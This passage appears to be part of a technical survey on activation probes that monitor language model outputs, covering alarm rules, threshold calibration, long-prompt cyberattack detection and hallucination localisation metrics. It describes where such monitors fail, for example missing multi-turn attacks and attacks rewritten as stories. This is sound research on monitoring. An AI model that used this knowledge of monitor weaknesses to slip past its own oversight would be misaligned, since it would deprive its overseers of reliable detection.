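| Softmax | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Attention | 75.1% | 69.7% |
| Softmax-weighted window losses | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| Top eight windows with variance penalty | 81.7% | 66.5% |

On the chemical tests, the new loss beats Cunningham and colleagues' loss by 2.8 points, but results vary by about as much between training runs. On the high-stakes data, it gains 0.6 points and is 3.2 points behind attention pooling, more than the 1.4-point maximum that He and colleagues give.

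They attribute the weaker results to the data. High-stakes examples average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons exchanges, and their labels follow a broad definition that no expert checked. Both explanations are plausible. A third is that high stakes often depend on the whole situation, so a method that concentrates on the highest-scoring windows discards useful context. Mean, softmax and attention pooling also use the complete text before giving a score. All three explanations predict the same result here, but shortening the weapons exchanges to 300 tokens while keeping their labels would help separate them.

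Alarming words in harmless text remain a problem. He et al. wrote 448 innocent prompts around 64 terms associated with biological weapons, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the ordinary tests. The new loss improved AUROC by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3 compared with Cunningham et al.'s loss. Most probes, including the new one, also flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Alarming words appear in many windows of such a conversation, so requiring high scores in several windows doesn't help.

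## Turning token scores into one alarm

A probe that scores every token of a 1,000-token response produces 1,000 numbers, but the monitor makes one decision from them, such as whether to stop the response. The rule for that decision can differ from the pooling rule used in training. The decision rule and its threshold determine how many harmless responses the monitor interrupts and how much harmful text users see before it acts.

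### How length multiplies false alarms

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when any token scores above the threshold, and each token in a harmless response has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so. A harmless response of n tokens then avoids an alarm with probability 0.999^n. For 1,000 tokens that is about 0.37, so about 63% of harmless responses of that length raise an alarm. The table also gives the false-alarm rate when the monitor requires four flagged tokens anywhere in the response.

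| Response length | Any flagged token | Four flagged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 9.5% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 1.9% |
| 4,000 tokens | 98% | 57% |

Raising the alarm only after four tokens cross the threshold works well on 1,000-token responses but not on 4,000-token ones, because the count never resets and benign crossings add up. If a single token can raise the alarm, keeping false alarms below 1% on benign 1,000-token responses means that only about one benign token in 100,000 can cross the threshold.

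Real token scores aren't independent. Neighbouring activations draw on almost the same earlier text, and a harmless response about a sensitive subject may score high throughout. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of neighbouring correct tokens. Itkin's detector is a separate recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, so a linear probe's scores may be less correlated.

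Correlation concentrates the false flags in fewer responses. If they came in runs of ten, the same 0.1% of tokens would set off alarms in about 10% of 1,000-token responses, instead of the 63% expected if flags were independent. The share of flagged tokens is therefore a poor guide to the share of interrupted responses, which has to be measured directly.

### Setting the threshold on whole responses

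For the any-token rule, a developer can record the highest token score in each of a set of complete harmless responses, then set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these maximums reaches it. With 1,000 responses and a limit of 1%, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest maximum, so that at most ten reach it. A much stricter limit needs far more data. At 0.05%, the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues' full system flagged live traffic, a set of 1,000 harmless responses would produce any alarm at most half the time.

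De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, set thresholds this way for probes that predict repetition loops, where a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. They allowed alarms on 5% of the healthy validation responses. On new responses from the same sources, the false alarm rate stayed close to that target, between 4.5% and 5.6% for every probe. On prompts from other sources it fell below 1%, but a threshold stricter than necessary can also delay alarms. On those prompts, the probes that left Llama and Mistral unchanged still detected nearly every loop, but only 20% of first alarms for Llama and 12% for Mistral came before the loop began.

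The harmless responses used for calibration also need realistic lengths. De Negri and colleagues found that their probes flagged a larger share of tokens in longer healthy responses. Calibrating on short answers would miss this rise, as well as the extra chances for an alarm that come with more tokens.

Averaging the scores doesn't remove the effect of length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examines this effect in detectors of AI-written text that average a score over the tokens. For one detector, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written texts flagged 29.4% of those with only 10 tokens. Averages over few tokens are noisier, so more of them cross the threshold by chance. Another score had a different average on short human-written texts, and there the threshold set on long texts was too strict and missed machine-written text. Anyone monitoring both short and long responses should therefore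 check the false-alarm rate separately at each length.

### What each rule costs

A stricter rule waits for more evidence, which reduces false alarms but delays real ones and misses brief problems. Suppose benign tokens have a logit of −3, suspicious ones have +4, and the threshold is 0. The last column gives the number of consecutive suspicious tokens before the alarm.

| Rule | One suspicious token | Four in a row | Tokens before the alarm |
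|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | Alarm | Alarm | 1 |
| Four flagged tokens | No alarm | Alarm | 4 |
| Moving average, a = 0.5 | Alarm | Alarm | 1 |
| Moving average, a = 0.1 | No alarm | No alarm | 6 |
| Highest 16-token window | No alarm | No alarm | 7 |
| Final token only | Only if it is last | Only if they are last | All of them |

The moving averages are exponential, which means that each new average mixes the latest logit with the previous average:

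m_t = a · z_t + (1 − a) · m_{t−1}

The average responds slowly when a is small. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on 16-token averages but use an exponential average in operation, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. Kramár and colleagues set a to 0.5 in their version of this rule, while He and colleagues set it to 0.1.

The table somewhat exaggerates how much the slower averages miss. In practice each rule would have its own threshold, and a smoothed score can use a lower one because smoothing reduces the peaks in harmless text.

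Stopping at the first window that scores above a threshold while the response streams gives the same verdict as comparing the finished response's highest window score with the same threshold. The streaming method can raise the alarm before the response ends.

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off for the Streaming Content Monitor by varying the number of flagged tokens needed to stop a response. As the number rose, precision increased from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Recall falls only a little on this dataset because harmful responses contain many tokens labelled harmful. It would fall far more for invented facts, where a response might contain only one wrong token.

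Another option is to accumulate evidence and start again when it runs out. Itkin tests this method, known as CUSUM, on hallucinations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − c)

The constant c lies halfway between the average logits of correct and hallucinated tokens. Correct tokens usually reduce the sum and hallucinated tokens increase it, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Unlike a running count of flagged tokens, the sum can return to zero, so a few false flags early in a long response don't raise it permanently.

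In Itkin's experiment, CUSUM was slightly faster than single scores but caught fewer hallucinations. With an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, the recurrent detector caught 30% of the responses containing a hallucination when it used single scores, and the average delay in those it caught was 13.4 tokens. With CUSUM, it caught 24%, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens. If every miss counts as a delay until the end of the response, the average delays for the detectors Itkin compared rise to between 56 and 66 tokens.

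Those results are poor for such a loose false-alarm limit. The responses average about 120 tokens, so a harmless one would trigger roughly one false alarm. However, De Negri and colleagues point out that Itkin's evaluation doesn't count alarms raised before the hallucination begins as detections, which probably lowers the recall.

A score read only at the end gives just one chance for a false alarm, but it comes too late to stop the response. As an extreme case, De Negri and colleagues include a rule that flags the last token of any response that reaches the token limit. All the loops in their data reach that limit, so the rule has an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models. But its median alarm comes about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop starts. The probes that leave the model unchanged have similar AUROCs, but their median first alarm comes 172 tokens before the loop starts on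 one model, 137 before on another, and 108 after on the third.

Even a streaming alarm usually comes after some of the harmful text. In an example from *ADTGuard*, a model offers ten suggestions for ridiculing someone in euphemistic language. The monitor stops the response at token 105 of 236, after the user has seen four of the suggestions. The token that triggers the alarm is a piece of formatting, so a reviewer would learn little from its position. A service could hold back a few dozen tokens until the monitor has checked the text after them, but every user would then wait slightly longer.

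### Finding an attack in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues encountered the length problem with probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattack requests. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, then tested them on long prompts made by surrounding a request with entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

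| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
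| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The mean dilutes the attack, since a 100-token request among 900,000 tokens has only about 0.01% of the weight. Attention pooling should help, but the other tokens can still outweigh the request. Suppose each token of the request gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the request would have 99.7% of the total weight, but in the 900,000-token prompt it would have only 25%. (The paper says that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, but its results show the opposite.)

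MultiMax replaces the weighted average with a maximum. The probe has several heads, each with its own weights for scoring tokens. It adds up the highest token score from each head, so extra code can't dilute the attack. But every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. A probe trained with attention pooling and then run with MultiMax missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

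The researchers set all the thresholds on validation data without long prompts. The harmless long prompts came from the same coding requests as the short ones in the table, so the additional code must account for the rise from 1.9% to 44%. For another MultiMax probe, with 20 heads, the rate rose from 1.1% to 82%. These are the study's clearest examples of why a threshold set on short text can't be trusted on long text.

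As a compromise, rolling attention calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. A suspicious token shares weight with only nine neighbours, and the averaging still gives some protection against isolated spikes. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments.

They also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at ones similar to MultiMax. The differences between its best design and rolling attention were not statistically significant.

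Training on long prompts can also solve the length problem. It reduced the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%. But training took 22 times the computing resources, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. Rolling attention, which changes the probe's architecture instead, did nearly as well without any long training prompts.

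The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks and none of the rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. More multi-turn examples would probably help, but since even the prompted model missed some rewritten attacks, these may be hard to recognise from any prompt-based judgment.

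### Passing doubtful prompts to a language model

With a single threshold, the probe's score determines how every prompt is classified, even when the probe can barely distinguish an attack from a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds and pair the probe with a prompted Gemini model. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Gemini classifies only the prompts with scores in between.

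To compare systems, the researchers combine the error rates on all their test sets. In setting thresholds, they give a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare and interrupting ordinary users is costly. A false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity counts less than half as much as a missed attack. The combined test error is 2.64% for the rolling attention probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs over 10,000 times as much to run. (Applying the stated weights to the published error rates doesn't reproduce these totals, so the separate rates are a safer guide.)

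Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gives a lower combined error than either classifier alone. Some cheaper settings also beat Flash, at about a fiftieth of its cost. The pair can beat Flash because the two classifiers make different mistakes, and the probe correctly decides some prompts that Flash would get wrong. However, the error bars are wide and the researchers identified the best settings from the test results, so the improvement over Flash is less certain than the cost saving.

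Cunningham and colleagues combine the two scores instead of letting the language model overrule the probe. When the probe sends an exchange to the second classifier, the final logit is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. This supports averaging the probe's and classifier's scores, which helps most when their errors differ. Passing an exchange on also has a much smaller downside than refusing it, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks.

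### Dropping an answer at the first suspicious token

Obeso and colleagues tested the any-token rule on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that language models often get wrong. They used LoRA probes with the KL penalty and dropped an answer as soon as one token scored above 0.5. With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

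Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all questions answered correctly. This share was 0.279 × 0.761 = 21.2% without the monitor and 0.504 × 0.191 = 9.6% with it, so the monitor removed about 55% of the correct answers. It also reduced wrong answers from 54.9% of all questions to 9.5%, a fall of 83%. The table gives the same calculation for all five models, per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Correct answers lost |
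|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 | 71% |

For every model, the probe removes a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones, but Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too high for practical use.

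For Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor removes 45.4 wrong answers and 11.6 correct ones per 100 questions, so it helps if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. But if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, it would be better to answer none of these questions, because nearly half of the answers that remain at this threshold are wrong. A lower threshold would make the remaining answers more reliable but leave even fewer of them.

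The same rule would work much worse on biographies like Norling's. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, it would have about a 75% chance of dropping an entirely accurate answer with 13 entities, if the errors were independent. Highlighting the doubtful names and dates would leave the rest of the answer intact, and a false alarm would only lead the reader to make an unnecessary check.

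## Checking whether the score marks the right place

Shuffling the token scores within each response would leave that response's average and maximum unchanged. An AUROC computed from either would also stay the same, but the highlighted words would now be random. A good response-level result therefore can't show that a probe marks the right tokens. Localisation has to be tested separately, on some responses in which people have marked the faulty tokens, even if the probe was trained only on response labels.

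Probes that classify whole texts well can fail this test. In the small Qwen experiment, the probe trained on averaged activations could classify answers but not locate the errors. *ICR Probe* (2025) describes a detector built to judge whole answers and gives its scores for single tokens in a few examples. The detector correctly gave low truth scores to wrong key words such as "Vietnam", but it was less reliable on frequent, uninformative tokens. Most tokens in a long answer are like this, so a display of these scores would be very noisy.

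### Three probes on one sentence

In one sentence from Ada Norling's biography, an annotator has marked "Ada Norling" as a correct entity and "14 June 1962" as a false one. The scores are invented, and a token is flagged if its score is above 0.5.

| Token | Annotator's label | Narrow probe | Early probe | Wide probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | correct entity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Norling | correct entity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
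| joined | none | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| the | none | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| observatory | none | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| on | none | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 14 | false entity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| June | false entity | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 19 | false entity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 62 | false entity | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| . | none | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In the next table, precision is the share of flagged tokens that lie in the false span, and recall is the share of tokens in the false span that the probe flags. Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of tokens that are both flagged and in the span, divided by the number that are flagged, in the span, or both.

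| Measure | Narrow probe | Early probe | Wide probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span-max AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token precision | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Token recall | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Token F1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Overlap (IoU) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| First alarm, relative to the start of the span | 3 tokens late | 4 tokens early | on time |
| Token F1 if only "62" counts as false | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |

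All three probes have a perfect span-max AUROC because each probe's highest score in the false span is above its highest score in the correct span. As in Obeso and colleagues' main results, only text inside the annotated spans counts, so the early probe's four alarms on "joined the observatory on" don't affect the AUROC.

Span-max also favours longer spans, since a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher. If the scores were random and independent, a false span of n tokens would outscore a correct span of m tokens with probability n/(n + m), which is 0.67 for a false span of ten tokens and a correct span of five. Scores within a span are correlated, so the real effect is probably smaller. But annotators sometimes mark a whole phrase when no single name is at fault, which could make false spans longer than correct ones.

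Token precision, recall and F1 count alarms anywhere in the response, but they depend on how much text the annotator marked. The narrow probe flags only the wrong digits, so its recall is 25% because the annotator also marked "14", "June" and "19". These measures also give long errors more weight. If a response contains one false phrase of 13 tokens and six false dates of two tokens each, a probe that flags only the phrase has a token recall of 52%, although it found only one of the seven errors.

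For a single response, overlap (IoU) gives no information beyond F1, because IoU = F1/(2 − F1). A near miss also scores 0 on both measures. If a probe flags only the full stop after "1962", it scores the same as if it had flagged a word three paragraphs away.

Measuring the distance from the first faulty token to the first alarm separates these two cases. But this measure ignores every later alarm and is undefined for responses without an alarm, so misses need separate reporting. Averaging the distances can also mislead, because one alarm 50 tokens early and another 50 tokens late average to zero. Comparing only the distributions of positions, as Fang and colleagues did, can mislead too. If two responses have errors at tokens 10 and 90 and alarms at tokens 90 and 10, respectively, the distributions match perfectly even though each alarm is 80 tokens from the error.

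### A high token AUROC with a low F1

Token-level AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can be high even when most flags are wrong. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) tested a separate detector on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on source documents, in which 5.6% of words are hallucinated. The detector had an AUROC of 0.845 but an F1 of only 0.24.

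Catching 70% of the faulty words while flagging 25% of the good ones would give about that F1. In 1,000 words, such a detector would flag 39 of the 56 faulty words along with 236 good ones. On PsiloQA, another dataset that Itkin used, 53% of tokens are hallucinated, and the same two rates would give an F1 of 0.73. F1 scores from datasets with very different shares of faulty tokens therefore can't be compared directly. (Min and colleagues report a smaller gap for TokenHD, whose token AUROC is 0.87 to 0.90 on maths problems where its F1 is in the sixties.)

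### Evidence that comes before or after the error

"The human heart has four atria" is false because the heart has two atria. An annotator would probably mark "four", since changing it to "two" makes the sentence true. But a probe has to score "four" before "atria" appears, when the sentence could still end with "chambers" and be true.

A streaming probe that fires at "atria" has therefore fired as soon as the sentence became false. If the annotator marked "four", the probe's token recall is 0 and its alarm counts as one token late. But the label isn't clearly right, because changing "atria" to "chambers" would also make the sentence true.

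Signals can also peak before the text becomes false. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how uncertain four models were at each token of the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth. Entropy and perplexity had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span, but every signal they tested was only slightly better than chance for later tokens. This is plausible because the rest of an invented name may be easy to predict once a model has written the first part. They tested uncertainty rather than probes, and the result for first tokens varied a lot between responses.

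The median span in their data was six to eight tokens long. A detector that flagged only the first token of every seven-token span would have perfect precision and timing, but a recall of 14% and an F1 of 0.25. In Obeso and colleagues' example "born in 2002", the error is instead at the end of the span, so no fixed position is the right one to test in every span.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes probes on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. In models above about 1 billion parameters, the probes detected hallucinations best before the model had written any output. The evidence for this timing is modest, since the advantage over a position four tokens later was statistically significant for two models and borderline for a third. If the pattern holds more widely, a high score at the start of an answer could be good at predicting an error without helping to locate it.

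### How well people agree on the place

A probe's localisation score is hard to interpret without a human score on the same test. Belikova and Rykov measured human performance on English answers from Mu-SHROOM by treating one annotator's marks as the prediction and the other annotators' marks as the reference. They used two versions of the reference, one with the characters that a majority of the others had marked and one with those that any of the others had marked.

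| Measure | Against the majority | Against anything marked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Overlap (IoU) | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

A person achieves an overlap of only 0.56 with the majority on these answers, so that score is better than it sounds. People score so low on exact span F1, which requires identical boundaries, that the same score would look like failure for a probe.

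Span Coverage F1 is a measure devised by Belikova and Rykov. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span, and its recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span. The narrow probe in the Norling example would get 1.00 for flagging "62", and the early probe would get 0 because its flagged run starts outside the date. The measure suits annotations that are longer than the error, but a high score is easy to get. When Belikova and Rykov kept only one character per reference span, about 3% of the reference characters, the score was still 1.00. The measure also can't show whether a probe has flagged the wrong part of a span, since flagging only "June" would score the same as flagging "62".

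Annotators can disagree much more than this. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) examines image descriptions in which three annotators marked hallucinations. Of the characters marked as hallucinated, 80% to 86% were marked by only one annotator. Some marks covered correct details attached to a misidentified object, or correct guesses about where a photograph was taken. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), overlap is measured against every character that at least one annotator marked. A detector that marked exactly the characters on which two or more annotators agreed would have an overlap of only 14% to 20% over the pooled text.

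The same task also uses correlation, which compares a detector's score for each character with the share of annotators who marked it. Correlation and overlap can give very different results for the same detector. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.422 and an overlap of 0.032 for one detector on English text. A badly chosen threshold could explain this, because only overlap depends on one.

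Responses without errors need a special rule, since the overlap of two empty sets is undefined. *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) gives the usual solution of setting the overlap to 1. A single false flag on a clean response then reduces its overlap from 1 to 0. If 40% of the test responses are clean, a detector that never flags anything scores 0.40 on average. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting clean solutions separately.

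### When the reference labels are wrong

Mistakes in the reference labels lower the measured score of a good probe. The earlier example of 1,000 entities used the error rates that Obeso and colleagues found. The annotating model flagged 161 of the 200 false entities and 126 true ones. A perfect probe would flag all 200 false entities and no true ones, but measured against these labels, its precision would be 81%, its recall 56% and its F1 0.66.

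A second probe that reproduced all the annotator's labels, including the mistakes, would have an F1 of 1.00 on the same test. Against correct labels, the results would be reversed, with 1.00 for the perfect probe and 0.66 for the copy. Testing a probe against the annotator that supplied its training labels can therefore lead to choosing the worse probe. The risk comes mainly from consistent mistakes, such as rejecting obscure facts, because a probe can't learn random mistakes.

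Min and colleagues used different models to label the training and test data, partly to prevent this. But the separation is incomplete, because both groups of models had the same annotation instructions, and GPT-5 and o3, which labelled the test data, also influenced the weighting of the training labels.

When annotators miss errors, counting alarms outside the marked spans can overstate the probe's mistakes. If an annotator overlooks a false date, a correct alarm on that date looks like a false one. Obeso and colleagues noticed that their probes sometimes flagged false details that weren't names or dates, such as a claim that something happened "at his residence in San Diego". Someone has to read at least a sample of the alarms outside the spans before counting them all as mistakes.

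### A procedure for checking localisation

A good check starts with a small set of the monitored model's own responses. Two people should mark each response independently, without seeing the probe's scores, and their marks should be recorded separately. For each error, they can mark the smallest text that would need to change, the widest stretch that a reader would accept as the error's location, and the first token at which the text is already false.

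| Error | Smallest text | Widest stretch | First false token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 June 1962" | "62" | "14 June 1962" | "62" |
| "four atria" | "four" or "atria" | "four atria" | "atria" |

An alarm anywhere in the widest stretch counts as finding the error, and the distance is measured from the first false token. Marking about 200 errors is enough for a useful estimate. If the probe finds 70% of them, the margin of error is about six percentage points, or somewhat more if many of the errors come from the same responses. With 50 errors, it is about 13 points. The threshold has to be set on other data, or the results will be too optimistic.

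The next test pairs each response with a clean version in which the error is corrected, for example by changing "1962" to "1967". An alarm on "observatory" will appear in both versions, which shows that it doesn't depend on the wrong year. A probe that has located the error should score "62" higher than "67". The corrected text isn't quite what the model would have written, and the edit may be unusual input for it, so the test also needs some responses that were originally correct.

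The next step is to run the probe over every token of the faulty and clean responses and count the alarms outside the widest stretches. Neighbouring flagged tokens should count as one alarm, since a reader sees them as one highlight. The count should be per response as well as per token. TokenHD-8B flags 1.3% of the tokens in correct maths solutions, which would be about four tokens in a 300-token solution. If the flagged tokens were spread evenly across solutions, nearly every correct solution would have a highlight.

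A shifted-label control tests how precisely the probe locates the labelled tokens. It slides the reference labels a few tokens in each direction and recomputes F1 for each shift. F1 should be highest with no shift. If it is highest when the labels are one token later, the probe is consistently one token late, and moving each highlight one token earlier would correct it. If F1 hardly changes over 20 tokens, the probe is responding to the passage or the whole response.

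Shifting the labels slightly may reveal little when the errors are long. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that the word after a hallucinated word is also hallucinated 90% of the time, so moving the labels by one word leaves about 90% of them on faulty words. The shift has to be longer than a typical span. A stricter control moves each label to a correct entity of the same type in the same response, such as from a false date to a true one. If a probe scores equally well on these labels, it has detected that the response is unreliable and that the labelled words are a date, but not which date is false.

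The same control can be used in training, by training a new probe on labels shifted by ten tokens. If it learns them almost as well as the real labels, the original result is weak evidence that the original probe detects the errors themselves.

Evaluations should report results separately for short, medium and long responses, because alarms outside the error and distances to it can both grow with length. Distances should be in tokens rather than percentages of the response, because an alarm that comes 5% too early is 5 tokens off in a 100-token answer and 50 off in a 1,000-token one. Response labels may also depend on length, although in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* answer length predicted the label with an AUROC of at most 0.59. For localisation, a simple baseline flags as many tokens in each response as the probe does, but at random positions. The probe should beat this baseline on the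 same measures at every length.

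## What labels cost and which kind to buy

Checking every name and date in a long answer costs roughly 60 times as much as asking a language model for one verdict on the whole answer. The single verdict is enough for many monitors. When it isn't, a developer can often reuse annotations that someone else has paid for.

### Prices per label

Obeso and colleagues paid about $0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 to annotate each long answer using web search, or about 5 cents for each of the 13 or 14 entities checked. Each answer took about 45 seconds. Annotating their 22,000 long training answers therefore cost about $15,400 and would have taken 275 hours one at a time. At the same price, the long test answers for all five models, including the medical answers, would add about $9,100.

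One call to a judging model is much cheaper. Its price is

cost = (n_in · P_in + n_out · P_out) / 1,000,000

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes, and P_in and P_out are the prices per million tokens. Suppose the judge reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and conversation, then writes a 200-token verdict. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o at $4 for input and $16 for output, so the call costs 1.1 cents. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $21 and $168, which raises the cost to 7.6 cents. The same paper puts a self-hosted model at no more than $0.25 per million tokens, or about 0.06 cents for this call. A judge that reasons at length costs more, because providers charge for reasoning as output. These prices predate the newest models, but the formula works with any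 price list.

Prices from real projects cover a similar range. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people and GPT-5.2 labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. Rykov and colleagues built PsiloQA, a set of about 70,000 short answers in which GPT-4o, given the source passage, marked the invented words. They also estimated the cost of the human span labels in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

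| Text | Annotator | Label | Price per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short comment | GPT-5.2, in batches | One verdict | $0.001 |
| Short comment | People | One verdict | $0.083 |
| Short answer, source passage supplied | GPT-4o | Spans | $0.008 |
| Answer, source passage supplied | Two people | Spans | about $0.51 |
| Long answer, no source supplied | Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | Spans | about $0.70 |

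The figure of $0.51 per answer is probably too low. RAGTruth's annotators earned $25 an hour, so $0.51 would cover only 36 seconds of work by each of the two who labelled an answer. They agreed on 91.8% of the response labels but only 78.8% of the spans, so finer labels also leave more disagreements to settle.

### Checking costs more than marking

Labelling the spans in a PsiloQA answer costs about a ninetieth as much as labelling one of Obeso and colleagues' long answers, which costs 70 cents. The difference in length explains some of this gap. But at GPT-4o prices, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 1,000 tokens of labelled entities would cost only 2.4 cents, so most of the 70 cents probably pays for the searches and for reading their results.

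To say reliably that an answer contains no invented facts, an annotator has to check the same names and dates as for span labels, and recording which ones are wrong then takes almost no extra work. The judge in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) produces both kinds of label in one step. It compares an answer with reference evidence, then returns a verdict on the whole answer and an exact copy of each invented passage. Even claim-by-claim labels can be cheap. Those in *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, took about 13,000 requests to GPT models and cost roughly $50 in total. The researchers had to label the data again after dropping a neutral category that had caused most of the disagreements, so it is worth testing the categories on a small sample first.

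Coarse labels save more judge calls when the target is harm. A judge can usually decide from the text alone whether a response is harmful, so one call is enough. Finding where the harm begins may take many calls. For example, judging a 20-sentence answer after each sentence takes 20 calls.

Human labels can cost far more than the advertised rate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers could use fewer than half of the answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Students recruited locally cost $68.75 in a pilot, so they were cheaper in the end despite their higher rate. According to the paper, API prices aren't the full cost of model labels either, because they leave out things such as the time people spend writing instructions and auditing the results.

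Labels inherited from a dataset, or from an instruction to deceive, cost nothing beyond generating the text, but the probe may learn the source or the instruction instead of the property the label is meant to mark. Matching responses against known correct answers is also nearly free if those answers already exist. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used matching on about 15,000 answers from Llama-2-7B to questions about a passage. A program accepted an answer if it contained a known correct answer or was close enough to one in meaning. For unanswerable questions, it accepted only replies saying that the passage didn't give the answer. A small open model also judged every answer, and its verdicts became the main training labels.

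Matching suits short answers. A biography of Ada Norling that mentioned "1967" anywhere would pass, whatever else it invented.

### How many coarse labels a probe needs

Response labels cost about a cent each, so the number needed hardly affects the budget. Checkervarty (2026) measured that number in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. Four language models wrote labelled conversations for three tasks: recognising high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Checkervarty trained softmax-pooled linear probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations and tested the probes on 14 other datasets.

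The table gives results for Gemma-3-27B when the generating models had a description of the kinds of conversation in the test. A probe counts as having levelled off once no further doubling of the data raises its AUROC by more than 0.01. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of real conversation and tested on the others.

| Task | Labels before levelling off | AUROC on other kinds |
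|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110–170 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | mostly 110–350 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 350 or more | 0.59 |

The tasks differ mainly in how well one kind of example substitutes for another. Within a single kind of conversation, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 generated examples to make half of its eventual gain, whichever task it was learning. Ignoring a supplied document and refusing without good reason are both failures to follow instructions, but training a probe on one teaches it little about the other. When the generating models received only a definition of the task and one example, the instruction probes reached an average AUROC of just 0.71 with 590 conversations, and more of the same data would probably not have fixed this.

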